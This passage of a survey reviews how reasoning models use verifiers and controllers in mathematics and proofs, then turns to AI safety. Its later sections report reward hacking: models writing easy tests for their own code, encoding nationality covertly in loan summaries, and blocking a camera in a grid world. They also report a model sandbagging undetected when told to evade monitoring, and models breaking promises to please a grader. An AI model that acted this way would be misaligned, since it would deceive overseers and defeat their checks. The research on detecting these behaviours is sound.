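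Frequent switching may also be a symptom of difficulty rather than a cause of failure, since a struggling model will try many approaches. *SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise found more premature switching on harder problems and in wrong answers. Better evidence that switching causes failure comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who lowered the scores that QwQ gives to words such as "alternatively" for the first few hundred tokens of each thought. A penalty of 3, the weakest they tried, makes such a word about 20 times less likely relative to the others. They report that accuracy improved on all three of their test sets without any training. But the penalty discourages the model from leaving a hopeless approach as much as a promising one.

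Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that models can learn this habit from their training data. They had gpt-oss-120b and a newer version of R1 solve the same set of about 500,000 problems, kept only the correct solutions, and trained four smaller models on each model's solutions. All four did better with the solutions from gpt-oss-120b, three by about 5 points and the fourth by 21.

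A language model then labeled the steps. In R1's solutions, 33 percent of the steps proposed a new idea and 62 percent developed the current one. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 23 and 75 percent. R1 followed 53 percent of its proposals with another proposal, compared with 34 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Explicit checks and returns to earlier points made up less than 5 percent of the steps in both models' solutions.

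To test whether the branching did the harm, Li and colleagues removed some of R1's solutions and trained again. They identified heavy branching by words such as "perhaps" and "another". These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B:

| R1 solutions used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 54.9% |
| Without the 10% that branch most | 58.5% |
| Without the 10% that branch least | 54.5% |
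| Without the 20% that branch most | 58.0% |
| Without the longest 20% | 48.4% |

Removing long solutions made the results considerably worse, so length was not the problem. The smaller model benefited from long arguments, but not from long series of ideas that the larger model had barely explored.

### One long search or many short attempts

The Stream of Search experiment left open whether writing out a search is worth the extra length. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested this with equal computation in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025). For each of two games, they trained one small model on written-out depth-first searches and another on the correct solutions alone. At test time, the first model wrote one long search, while the second wrote many independent solutions and succeeded if any was right.

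In Countdown, the independent attempts did better than the long search at every compute budget, but the long search did better on hard Sudoku puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

Solution length may explain part of the difference. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, while these Sudokus have about 60 empty cells. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, a single attempt succeeds 86 percent of the time with three steps, but less than 5 percent of the time with 60. A model that can backtrack doesn't have to get all 60 right in one pass.

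Qin and colleagues found two further reasons for the result in Countdown. The search model copied the inefficient order of the searches in its training data, while the other model often found solutions in fewer than ten attempts. The search model also wrote out steps it could have worked out internally. When the researchers left the last step of each search out of the training data, the search model did about as well as the other model. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies also helped, but the search model still did worse. Doubling the length of a search also more than doubles the computation, because the model has to take account of all the earlier tokens when it generates each new one.

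Reinforcement learning consistently improved the search model, which discovered strategies that weren't in its training examples. The other model got better at solving puzzles on the first attempt but worse when it had many attempts. This difference may help explain why backtracking is so prominent in models like R1, which learned through reinforcement learning and not only from imitation.

The independent attempts also benefited from a perfect verifier, since a program can check a finished Countdown or Sudoku solution immediately. Without one, the system would have to pick a solution by majority vote or with an imperfect verifier.

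Xiang and colleagues cite a different test, by Snell and colleagues, in which a model trained to revise its earlier solutions did better than independent sampling of the same number of solutions.

### Backtracking without text

Some experimental models do their intermediate reasoning without writing it down. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its hidden state through the same few layers repeatedly before it produces a token. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) stopped Huginn after each of 30 passes and recorded the probability it gave to each answer on 260 multiple-choice questions.

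In 32 percent of cases, the model settled on one answer for at least three passes and then moved to another. For example, when asked what starfish are, it first favored "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 percent higher when the model changed its answer. Those cases ended on the right answer 52 percent of the time, so if the gain is relative, the others were right about 39 percent of the time. The two groups contain different questions, so the changes may not have caused the difference. Still, the experiment shows that a model can revise an answer without producing any text for a verifier to read. Outsiders could follow the process here because Huginn's design lets them decode every intermediate state.

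### Critiques inside the chain of thought

Stepwise Think-Critique (Xu et al., December 2025) uses one model to generate reasoning steps and, as a distinct task, to critique them. The critiques stay in the context and can influence the next step, but no controller acts on them, so a step that the model marks as wrong remains in the solution.

The full version uses the model's own verdicts on its steps as extra rewards for its reasoning. It recognized 58 percent of wrong steps on AIME problems, up from 38.5 percent without the extra rewards, but only 68 percent of wrong final answers, down from 82 percent. Average accuracy rose by only 1.2 points.

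The critiques can be unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, *x* and *y* are both greater than 1, and the model correctly reasons that certain logarithms are positive. The critique marks the step as wrong because the sign "depends on x and y", which is false for numbers greater than 1.

The verdicts were more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Xu and colleagues discarded the solutions whose final verdict was negative and took a majority vote among the rest. This beat an ordinary vote among the same number of solutions by 10 to 27 points on the 2024 AIME, or three to eight problems. However, it also used more computation, because the critiques take extra tokens.

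Training raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 17.5 to 30.4 percent, with its reasoning limited to 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek had measured 28.9 percent for the same model before this training, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so much of the improvement could come from learning to finish sooner. A version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without critiques, would have shown how much the critiques contributed.

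### A verifier used only in training

A separate verifier can also help train a reasoning model that then runs without it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues presented APIVIS, which uses a value model to guide a search during reinforcement learning. For each problem, the generator writes three solutions normally and three with the search. At certain points in a searched solution, the generator proposes several next chunks of text. The search tries them out, repeatedly drops the lower-scoring half, and keeps the best one. Training then compares the final answers of all six solutions.

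If all six are wrong, this comparison teaches the model nothing. APIVIS therefore also trains the generator to imitate searched chunks that raised the estimated value, even in solutions that ended in a wrong answer. At test time, the generator works alone. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Training method | Accuracy | Training time |
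|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 19.0% | – |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 36.8% | 6.3 hours |
| Branching search without a value model (LATR) | 36.5% | 38.6 hours |
| Monte Carlo tree search (TS-LLM) | 36.2% | 40.2 hours |
| APIVIS | 40.0% | 20.1 hours |

The two other search methods took about six times as long as ordinary training and gained nothing, which fits DeepSeek's experience. APIVIS gained 3.2 points but took three times as long as ordinary training. All methods ran for the same number of training steps, so it is unclear what ordinary training would have achieved with the extra time. Each result also comes from a single run.

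The value model is the weak part. It stayed fixed while the generator improved, and in a test on 35 problems at the end of training, the chunk it scored highest was no better than the average candidate. Liu and colleagues prove that the search can't make solutions worse if the values are exact. If the values can be off by up to ε, the success rate can fall by at most 2*K*ε, where *K* is the number of searched chunks. With ten chunks and errors of up to 0.05, that limit is 1, so the theorem allows a loss of any size.

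### What a separate verifier could still add

R1's results on the 2024 AIME suggest how much a verifier could improve accuracy by choosing among a strong model's solutions. A single solution was right 79.8 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 64 solutions was right 86.7 percent of the time. At least one of the 64 was right for 90 percent of the problems, so a perfect verifier would have solved one more of the 30 problems than the vote did.

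A separate verifier could help more by saving computation than by improving accuracy. R1 used over 18,000 tokens on the hardest contest problems, so generating 64 solutions to one such problem would take more than a million. A verifier that needed only a few solutions to match the accuracy of a vote over 64 would be useful even if it were never more accurate. MetaCtrl roughly halved the length of reasoning models' solutions, which suggests that an outside controller can also save tokens within a single solution.

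A verifier might also improve on the blanket penalty for switching. It could score the approach that the model is about to abandon, and the controller could have the model continue only if the score was high. The verifier would need to be more accurate than the judge in Wang and colleagues' study. With its 18 percent error rate, that judge would keep the model working on four or five out of 25 hopeless approaches.

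Existing tests at matched computation cover only parts of the question. Qin and colleagues compared one long search with many attempts, but used small models, two games and a perfect checker. Cinquin and colleagues found that tree search with a PRM was no better than choosing among eight finished solutions, but their generator was not a reasoning model. A more direct test would use one reasoning model to compare a single long solution, a vote among several solutions, and a solution guided by a separate verifier, with the same total computation for each, including the verifier's.

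All these comparisons use problems whose answers a program can check. A written proof has no final number to reward or vote on, and DeepSeek returned to a trained verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, its later system for mathematical proofs.

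## Generate, check and revise in proofs and research mathematics

A correct proof and a failed one usually end with the same line, the theorem itself, so a program can't grade a proof by its last line. Rollouts from a partial proof can't be scored against a known answer either. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often declare wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws are obvious.

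A system that writes proofs needs a verifier that checks the argument. In most current systems, the verifier checks a complete draft instead of a single step, and the controller can then accept the draft, repair it or start again.

### Aletheia

Google DeepMind presented Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, in February 2026. It runs on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that explores several ideas in parallel. Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, show its loop in a flowchart with three exits from the verifier:

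| Verdict | What happens next | Closest action in a step-by-step loop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The system outputs the proof | Stop |
| Minor fixes needed | A reviser edits the draft and returns it to the verifier | Backtrack a few steps |
| Critically flawed | The generator writes a new draft | Return to the problem and try again |

Aletheia's generator, verifier and reviser are all calls to the same Gemini base model. Aletheia returns no solution if it reaches its limit on attempts before the verifier approves one.

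Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, separated checking from writing because they observed that a model can recognize flaws it missed while writing if it is prompted suitably and sees the final draft without the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that training may encourage models to guess or bluff, or that a long chain of thought may act as misleading evidence for its own conclusion. They did not test which explanation is right.

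On 30 olympiad-style problems, Aletheia scored 93 percent, while Deep Think with the same base model reached about 90 percent at its largest compute budget. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46 percent and Deep Think about 38 percent. Human experts graded both tests. Aletheia differs from Deep Think in its reviser and prompts as well as its verifier, so these results don't isolate the effect of a separate verifier.

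Feng and colleagues also ran Deep Think on 13 research problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved eight of them with twice the computation. The comparison favors Aletheia because the team chose only problems it had already solved, and it might not solve all 13 again.

Aletheia can return no answer, which makes the answers it does return more reliable. It answered fewer than 60 percent of the PhD-level exercises, but more than 82 percent of those answers were right. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers in exchange for greater accuracy, because checking a proof takes so much time.

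### What Aletheia's verifier missed

In December 2025, the team tried an earlier version on 700 problems from a website that collects the open questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Aletheia returned a solution | 212 |
| Mathematicians could judge it right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading Erdős did not intend | 50 |
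| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Four of the 13 fully or partly solved a problem for the first time, as far as the team could tell. The literature already contained solutions to the other nine.

The verifier approved all 137 flawed solutions, but it may have screened out many more. If Aletheia was right to return nothing for the other 488 problems, it withheld an answer on 78 percent of the problems where it had no valid solution. Most of the accepted solutions were still wrong because the generator rarely produced correct ones. With the same screening and a generator that solved half the problems, about 82 percent of the accepted solutions would be right.

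The 50 misread problems are a different kind of failure, because the proofs were valid. Feng and colleagues found that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in the way that is easiest to answer. A verifier that misreads the question in the same way will approve the result.

Citations cause similar problems. Training the model to use web search greatly reduced the number of invented papers, but its output still cited real papers for results they don't contain. In one example, Aletheia's output credits a "classical result" to a 1976 paper that doesn't include it. To catch these errors, the verifier has to look up the cited paper as well as read the proof.

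A stronger version of Aletheia attempted FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose authors kept the solutions private until February 13, 2026. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran it twice, with different base models. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. By majority opinion, experts accepted four solutions from one run and five from the other. Each of the six problems had at least one accepted solution.

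In response to a final prompt, the model labeled each proof "correct", "fixable" or "wrong" before the experts saw it. The model labeled one proof of Problem 7 "fixable" and revised it, but experts still found a critical flaw. The argument relied on a claim about symmetries of geometric spaces that can fail for infinite ones. Repairing the draft was the wrong choice, since the other run solved the problem with a different proof.

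Experts can disagree too. Five of seven accepted the solution to Problem 8. Nobody found an error, but two thought it left out too much detail.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

Aletheia's public description covers how the parts work together. DeepSeek also published how it trained the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, which it released in November 2025. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to describe any flaws and then give a score, with the reward

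reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this formula, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the correct score of 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. A generator that revises the proof using this feedback would then rewrite a sound passage and leave the real error in place.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a *meta-verifier* on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It checks whether the flaws the verifier describes are real and justify its score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's ratings both shaped the reward and measured the improvement, some of the increase may come from analyses that earn higher ratings without being better.

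Checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, because the checker knows where to look. The team used this difference to replace human labels in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analyzed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. A proof got a low score if the votes upheld enough of the harshest analyses, and a score of 1 if they upheld no reported problem. The pipeline discarded unclear cases.

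The generator had its own weakness. When it wrote and graded a proof in one reply, it tended to declare success even if the verifier could easily find flaws. The team added its self-assessment to the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of self-score × quality of self-analysis

The verifier scores the proof, and the accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus the distance between the two scores. The values in the table are calculated for a self-analysis of perfect quality.

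| Verifier's score | Generator's self-score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for hiding it, though much less than for a correct proof. But the formula doesn't reward the generator for expressing doubt. If a proof has a 60 percent chance of scoring 1 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 0, the generator maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a score of 1.

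In the finished system, the same model writes and checks the proofs, so the verifier is separate only in that it runs in a separate call. For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks before any revision. It keeps the 64 best proofs, pairs each with eight of the analyses from its checks, and writes a revision for every pair. This is a kind of beam search over whole proofs. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

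Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks catches more errors, but it also rejects many more correct proofs. If each check has a 1 percent chance of rejecting a correct proof, that proof will fail at least one check almost half the time.

Mathematicians graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, the generator could usually identify the real flaws in its own proofs.

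### When one objection is enough

This kind of loop does not require specially trained models. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline for the same Olympiad, and it worked with different companies' models. Feng and colleagues report that its hand-written solver and verifier raised GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 to gold-medal level.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, looked for a cheaper way to check proofs than 64 full readings. Their method rejects a proof as soon as any check finds an error, and they tested three ways to divide the work:

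- **Simple:** check the whole proof several times.
- **Vertical:** split the proof into short passages and check each one closely.
- **Progressive:** check the whole proof, then its halves, then its quarters, and stop at the first error.

The progressive version worked best for the same amount of computation. With three levels, it needs at most seven checks. On 300 solutions to olympiad problems, GPT-5-mini caught about 68 percent of the flawed solutions in a single reading and 84 percent with the progressive version, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 92 to 86 percent. Majority voting again made almost no difference.

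The team also reviewed rejections that the benchmark counted as mistakes:

| Verifier | Rejections reviewed | Serious error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Many of the strong models' rejections were right and the human labels were wrong, so the benchmark underrates those models. Rejecting a proof on a single objection is a bad rule for a weak verifier like the Qwen model, because its false alarms would keep sending correct proofs back for repair.

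*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) adds a second check to filter out false alarms. In its system, OSVerify, one agent proposes errors and another checks whether each is real and serious. The system rejects a proof only if the second agent confirms an error. This agent's role is similar to that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which checks the verifier's analyses.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives results for gpt-oss-120b with at most 5 percent of valid solutions rejected. On Hard2Verify, a vote among 16 checks caught 69.2 percent of the invalid solutions, while OSVerify, which Liu helped develop, caught 84.7 percent. On a set built from FirstProof problems, the vote caught 35.9 percent and OSVerify caught 58.0 percent. These sets contain only 37 and 35 valid solutions, so the 5 percent limit allows just one false rejection in each.

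### Research agents with a separate controller

Liu also helped develop three open-source systems that write proofs. Rethlas, the simplest, alternates between a generator and a verifier. The generator keeps a record of failed approaches. The verifier starts each check with only the draft and its references in context. When all plans for a problem have failed, the generator looks for the obstacle they share and uses it to choose new plans.

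Rethlas still follows one main idea at a time and rereads its whole draft in every round. Its successor, Danus, therefore gives planning to a separate agent and divides the power to act among three roles:

| Role | Can do | Can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent (controller) | Plan approaches and assign work | Submit proved facts |
| Workers (generators) | Write and submit proofs of small facts | Decide whether a proof is right |
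| Verifier | Accept or reject each fact | Write to the shared memory |

The system stores accepted facts in a graph that records which facts depend on which. If someone later finds an error in one fact, the system can remove that fact and everything that depends on it, and keep the rest. A controller that cuts a single chain of thought back to the error would also delete later steps that don't depend on it.

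In a test on a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence), Rethlas produced three drafts, and its own verifier rejected them all. Danus solved the problem in about five days with seven workers. It accepted 3,157 facts, but the proof of the main theorem used only 499 of them. The test covered one problem, and Danus used far more computation than Rethlas, so the result doesn't show how much the separate controller contributed.

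Pharos, a later version for stronger models, keeps a list of approaches with their status and what to try next. It found a new proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry in about 20 hours without human help. It explored seven main approaches and combined two in the final proof, which used four of its 273 accepted facts. GPT-6 Astra Pro had failed in an ordinary chat, even with many rounds of expert guidance.

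### Lean as a verifier

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so no language model has to judge the reasoning. If a proof passes, it proves the formal statement.

Lean checks only whether each proof step is valid, so a search in Lean needs some other way to estimate which steps are promising. Suppose the goal is to prove that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. Rewriting the expression as *n*(*n* + 1) nearly finishes the proof, because one of two neighboring numbers is always even. Rewriting it as (*n* + 1)² − (*n* + 1) is equally valid but brings the proof no closer. Lean accepts both steps, just as an arithmetic checker accepts 4 + 4 = 8 in the Game of 24.

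Formal and informal systems have achieved similar results in competitions. Seed-Prover, which writes Lean proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, as many as the informal system DeepSeekMath-V2. Research mathematics is harder to formalize, and *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* still describes formalization as costly.

Several projects therefore work out the proof in ordinary language first and then translate it into Lean. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas writes an informal proof that passes its verifier, and a second agent, Archon, translates it into Lean and fills any gaps. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) used Gemini Deep Think to write a proof in mathematical physics and Claude Code to turn it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026)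 formalized seven theorems from two research papers, including the solution to an Erdős problem that Aletheia had found.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. Aletheia's 50 misread Erdős problems could all have passed in Lean if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings. But checking statements takes much less reading than checking proofs. OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

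### Research mathematics in late 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that an unreleased model had attempted. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received a single prompt for most problems. About 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

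OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Liu reports that OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in eleven of the preprints and that experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revision. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, so an additional verifier was useful even for the work of one of the strongest models. Liu doesn't say how many false alarms OSVerify raised on these papers.

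Other results from 2026 relied on Lean from the start. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with a short explanatory note. Nobody can read that much line by line, so Lean's kernel had to check it.

In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI says that an internal version of Astra found the arguments for the August results, people used the same model to write the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Lean was therefore a separate verifier at the end, but it is unclear from this passage whether another verifier guided the search.

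The October release also leaves open whether a single prompt started one long chain of thought or many hidden rounds of writing and checking by separate agents, so we can't count the 372 results as evidence for or against separate verifiers.

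## What step-by-step checking offers for AI safety

Most of the verifiers described so far exist to produce more right answers. Some AI safety researchers want them because, if people can follow and approve every step a system takes, the system may have less opportunity and less incentive to do things its developers don't want.

### The case for supervising the process

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organization, described a spectrum of machine learning systems from outcome-based to process-based. An outcome-based system learns from feedback on final results and uses whatever internal methods work. A process-based system follows steps that people understand and supervise directly. They compare process-based systems to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they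 had seen similar telescopes succeed.

Their main safety argument is that outcome measures can be gamed. Developers can measure how highly advice is rated more easily than whether it was good. A capable system trained on ratings might eventually learn to deceive the raters or tamper with the measurements if that works better than giving good advice. If each component instead learns only to do its own well-understood job, training doesn't reward any component for distorting the final measurement.

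This argument works only if little unexplained computation happens inside each component. If a model reasons privately for hours and then writes one readable line, a supervisor who approves that line learns little about the reasoning behind it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that supervising steps would make AI more useful when outcomes, such as the effects of a policy over 30 years, arrive too late to learn from. Developers would have to divide the task into pieces that people can judge now. In Stuhlmüller and Byun's example, a system that advises on iron supplements would define the question, search for studies, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest.

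They expected strong competition from outcome-based training, which was already dominant in computer vision and language processing. A commenter on their post doubted that process-based systems would remain process-based, because their owners would face pressure to optimize the whole system for results. DeepSeek later made a similar choice when it dropped process rewards and trained R1's reasoning mainly on final answers.

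An *alignment tax* is the performance lost by making a model safer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, because it improved results and also rewarded reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI said it was unknown how widely this result applies beyond mathematics.

Even in mathematics, the evidence, which comes from Lightman and colleagues' experiment, covers only part of the claim. The verifiers only chose among finished solutions, so the experiment didn't test whether process supervision makes a model reason in a more acceptable way, or what drawbacks that would have.

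### Approving a step without rewarding its results

"Process supervision" can mean scoring whether each step is correct, or it can mean approving an action in advance and never rewarding the model for what happens afterward. The second is stricter because ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for all the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to take a harmless-looking step because it makes a later reward easier to get.

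Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on the stricter meaning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified notation, the two methods train step *i* to maximize different totals:

ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the immediate reward for step *i*, and *T* is the last step. The approval *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without observing its consequences. A model trained this way can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgment rather than by discovering which sequences of actions get the most reward.

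### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried both methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote the tests for its own code. In the first step, the model received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. In the second step, it wrote code to pass those tests. Another language model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character.

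Suppose the problem is to decide whether a number has some complicated property. The model could write ten correct tests that all use numbers with the property, so the right output is always "True". The lengths and pass rates below are invented to show how the rewards would work:

| Tests | Code | Share passed | Length penalty | Reward for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | A real attempt, 300 characters | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
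| All expect "True" | Always returns "True", 50 characters | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both sets of tests get the same rating because all the tests are valid and correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with the code's reward, which is higher when the tests are easy, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA trains that step only on the rating, so easy tests earn no extra reward.

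The team trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, on 649 problems and with identical rewards. The first group learned to write tests that were easy to pass. These models earned more reward than the MONA models, but their code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Both groups tried writing easy tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced this behavior.

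The setup was artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the team told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. MONA also can't stop cheating that takes only one step, so the overseer has to catch it directly. In the second step, for example, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output.

### How outcomes come back in

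How the overseer decides what to approve matters as much as the training method. In another of the team's experiments, a model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, so the decision depended on nationality even though the summary never mentioned it.

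MONA prevented this when a language model rated the summary. The team then based approval on rollouts, in which a frozen model made the decision from each summary and the result determined the score. The summaries again began to carry hidden information about nationality, because this led to better decisions by the training data's standard.

Rollout labels for PRMs depend on outcomes in the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd's method among those that MONA rules out. Training controllers such as MetaCtrl on final answers also creates outcome pressure. Even human step labels don't remove this pressure if training adds later steps' scores to an earlier step's reward.

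| What a step is rewarded for | Can later results increase its reward? |
|---|---|
| The final answer | Yes |
| The share of rollouts that succeed | Yes, through the simulated results |
| Its own correctness plus later steps' scores | Yes, through the later scores |
| Approval in advance and nothing else | No |

Rewarding a model for its final result does little harm on a contest problem with a known answer, since the right answer is most of what the developer wants. It is more dangerous when a bad result can easily pass the final check.

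People can't approve every step in a large training run, so a trained model would probably have to do it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a small grid world where the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the reference results, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way 91.5 percent of the time, and those trained using MONA with exact approval never did. With the best trained approver, the agent also never cheated, but it completed the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with exact approval. Heath's pilot runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have learned too little to either cheat or complete the task.

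### Whether the text shows what determined the answer

A verifier of proofs needs only the text, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it. Judging why a system recommends an action is harder. The stated reasons have to be *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what actually determined the model's choice. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this can fail, each with its own test:

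| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer, then writes reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
| The model needs the extra computation, but the words don't reflect it | Alter the steps, and see whether performance changes as expected |
| The choice of words carries hidden information | Reword the text, and see whether performance drops |

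Measured faithfulness varies widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models that used a hint disclosed it in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. It also cites faithfulness scores from 39.7 to 89.9 percent for 12 open-weight models, where training method predicted the score better than model size did. *Lie to Me* (2026), which evaluated open-weight models, notes that unfaithful chains of thought tend to be longer, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

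*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports an experiment in which training on correct answers alone lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. In another experiment, researchers corrupted individual steps, and those in roughly the last 15 to 30 percent of the chain had no influence on the answer. If a verifier flagged an error in one of those steps, the controller would rewrite it without affecting the answer.

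Explanations can still be informative without being complete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps another model predict what it will do when the question changes slightly. The score is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The explanations helped in the earlier work, but *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such gain for two Qwen models. It attributes the difference to the tasks, since the earlier work had models explain classifications of structured data, while the later study looked at mistakes and odd behavior on open-ended prompts. Supervisors most need good explanations in the second kind of case. Both studies tested explanations rather than a chain of thought written before the answer, which might do better or worse.

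Some of the newest models are also harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Davies and Bearman note that Astra can also complete many more tasks without a chain of thought, which leaves a step verifier with nothing to read.

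### Learning to please the grader

A generator trained on a verifier's scores might learn to do good work or to do whatever it believes the verifier rewards. The two are hard to tell apart when the verifier rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader.

Researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, and the task tempted it to break that promise. The models were early and late versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

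| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise if the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who tested it only in that situation would have thought training had improved it. The result also held on a second task, in which the model had an incentive to falsify a report.

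The team also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. All the versions came from a single training run, and the grader in the documents judged coding work, not individual reasoning steps.

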